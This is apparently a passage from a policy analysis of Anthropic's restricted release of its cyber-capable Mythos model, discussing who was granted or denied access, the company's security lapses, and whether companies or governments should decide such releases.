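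Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, so a Fable customer uses about as much computing power as a Mythos customer. Yet Anthropic sold Fable to everyone and kept Mythos for vetted users. The risk of hacking can explain that difference, but a shortage of hardware can't. The timing of the June release can't show which of the two concerns mattered, because by then Anthropic had both cut the price and built stricter classifiers.

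The answer is less certain for April. Anthropic's system card gives the model's hacking skills as the main reason for the restriction, and nothing released since contradicts it. But Mythos Preview was also expensive to run, which made the cautious choice much easier. Restricting the model would have been a harder test of the company's principles if it had been as cheap to run as Opus 4.6.

### Who was left out

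Anthropic's choice of partners favoured large American companies. All eleven outside launch partners were based in the United States, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. Other big American banks soon began testing the model, but European banks had no access. The French AI company Mistral started building its own model in response. Lagarde had praised the restriction even though it shut out banks that the European Central Bank supervises.

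The US Treasury was still trying to get access to the model a week after the announcement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American banks and power plants, did not have the model, although some other agencies were using it.

Brett J. Goldstein argued in The New York Times that Mythos put individuals and smaller teams at a "cybersecurity disadvantage". A large software company with the model could search its own code in April, while a small one had to rely on weaker tools and risk attackers getting something better first.

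Schneier and David Lie made a more technical version of the complaint in an essay for the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail, which the blog republished on 17 April as *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. Language models do best on material that resembles their training data. For software, that means popular open-source projects, browsers and the Linux kernel. Anthropic's partners were mostly companies that make or depend on such software. Medical devices, factory controls and the systems of regional banks resemble the training data much less, so Mythos might find few vulnerabilities in them on its own. But an attacker who knew the field could supply the missing knowledge and use the model to find more, and the defenders with the same knowledge were not among Anthropic's partners. Schneier and Lie wanted access for academic researchers and specialists in these fields.

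Readers of the blog raised two good objections. One pointed out that the essay didn't discuss the risks of wider access, and asked how much those risks would grow once professors shared the model with their students. Another doubted that anyone needed Mythos to break into industrial or medical software, which is typically very insecure already. If so, owners of these systems would gain more from fixing obvious problems than from a better tool for finding subtle ones.

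Anthropic's choice also helped organizations and people who weren't partners, because anyone who installs a partner's fixes benefits. Starting with the makers of widely used software therefore protected the most people for each flaw found. It didn't help companies that had written their own software or had old machines that nobody could update.

Later changes addressed part of the complaint. The June expansion brought in organisations from more than 15 countries, and Anthropic had paid for open-source security work from the start. On 8 October it also launched OSS Scanner, which searches qualifying open-source projects for flaws at no charge if their maintainers opt in. No person checks its reports before they go out, so maintainers, many of whom are short of time, have to weed out the mistakes themselves. For European banks and small firms, these changes came months after the large American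 companies had started work.

Anthropic also turned down a request from a member of a Chinese think tank. American officials thought the Chinese government was almost certainly behind the request, which the Chinese embassy denied. This refusal is easy to defend if the reason for the restriction was the model's hacking skill. That reason does not explain the exclusion of a German savings bank, which was most likely due to a lack of staff and computers.

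### Anthropic's own security record

In April Anthropic asked the public to trust it to decide who could use a dangerous model and to keep everyone else out. Twelve days earlier, it had been storing its launch plans where outsiders could read them. In between, on 31 March, Fortune reported that the company had also mistakenly leaked the source code of its AI coding tool.

Anthropic said the first leak had not affected its core systems or customer data. That distinction is reasonable, because a forgotten setting in a blog publishing system is weak evidence of how well a company guards its model, and nobody has reported that outsiders obtained a copy of Mythos. But the leak happened because a person failed to follow a simple procedure, and controlling access to a model also depends on people following procedures.

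The unauthorised access of 7 April damaged Anthropic's case more, because it involved the model. The intruders were reportedly a few members of a private Discord group who used details from a data breach at another company, Mercor.

This record is a reason to let outsiders inspect Anthropic's controls and to ask the company to show how it limits access, instead of trusting its assurances. It is a poor argument for a general release, which would have given every hacker the access that a few intruders got.

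### Whether a company should decide

Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to be responsible and called its decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness". But they objected to a private company choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They argued that it would inevitably miss things, and that if it missed a flaw in the software that runs a hospital, the people harmed would have had no say in the decision.

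The public also had too little information to judge the decision. Anthropic had reported that its security contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases, but had not disclosed how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. The review figures Anthropic published in May partly supported this concern, especially about the severity ratings. Schneier and Lie wanted countries to coordinate independent audits, compulsory publication of such figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

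Anthropic could hardly have waited for such a system, since none existed in April and Schneier and Lie themselves expected regulation to take a long time. Selling the model to everyone would also have been a private company's decision affecting people who had no say. That decision would have been harder to reverse, because an attacker could have kept any exploits written before the company changed its mind. The objection is therefore mainly that Anthropic had to explain so little about its choice.

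Altman had a similar worry about concentrated power, but he said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. He thought some people in the industry used safety as a reason to keep AI in the hands of a small group. Broader releases would give more people the technology, but OpenAI would still decide when and on what terms.

In June the government overruled Anthropic and restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the Trump administration to reverse the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, told Axios, "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). A democratic government has a better claim than a company to make such decisions, but the public learned even less about the reasons for this order than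 about the reasons for Anthropic's own restriction in April.

The US government now helps Anthropic review applications for the highest tier of access. Other countries have no announced role in these decisions, though their hospitals and power grids may run the same software.
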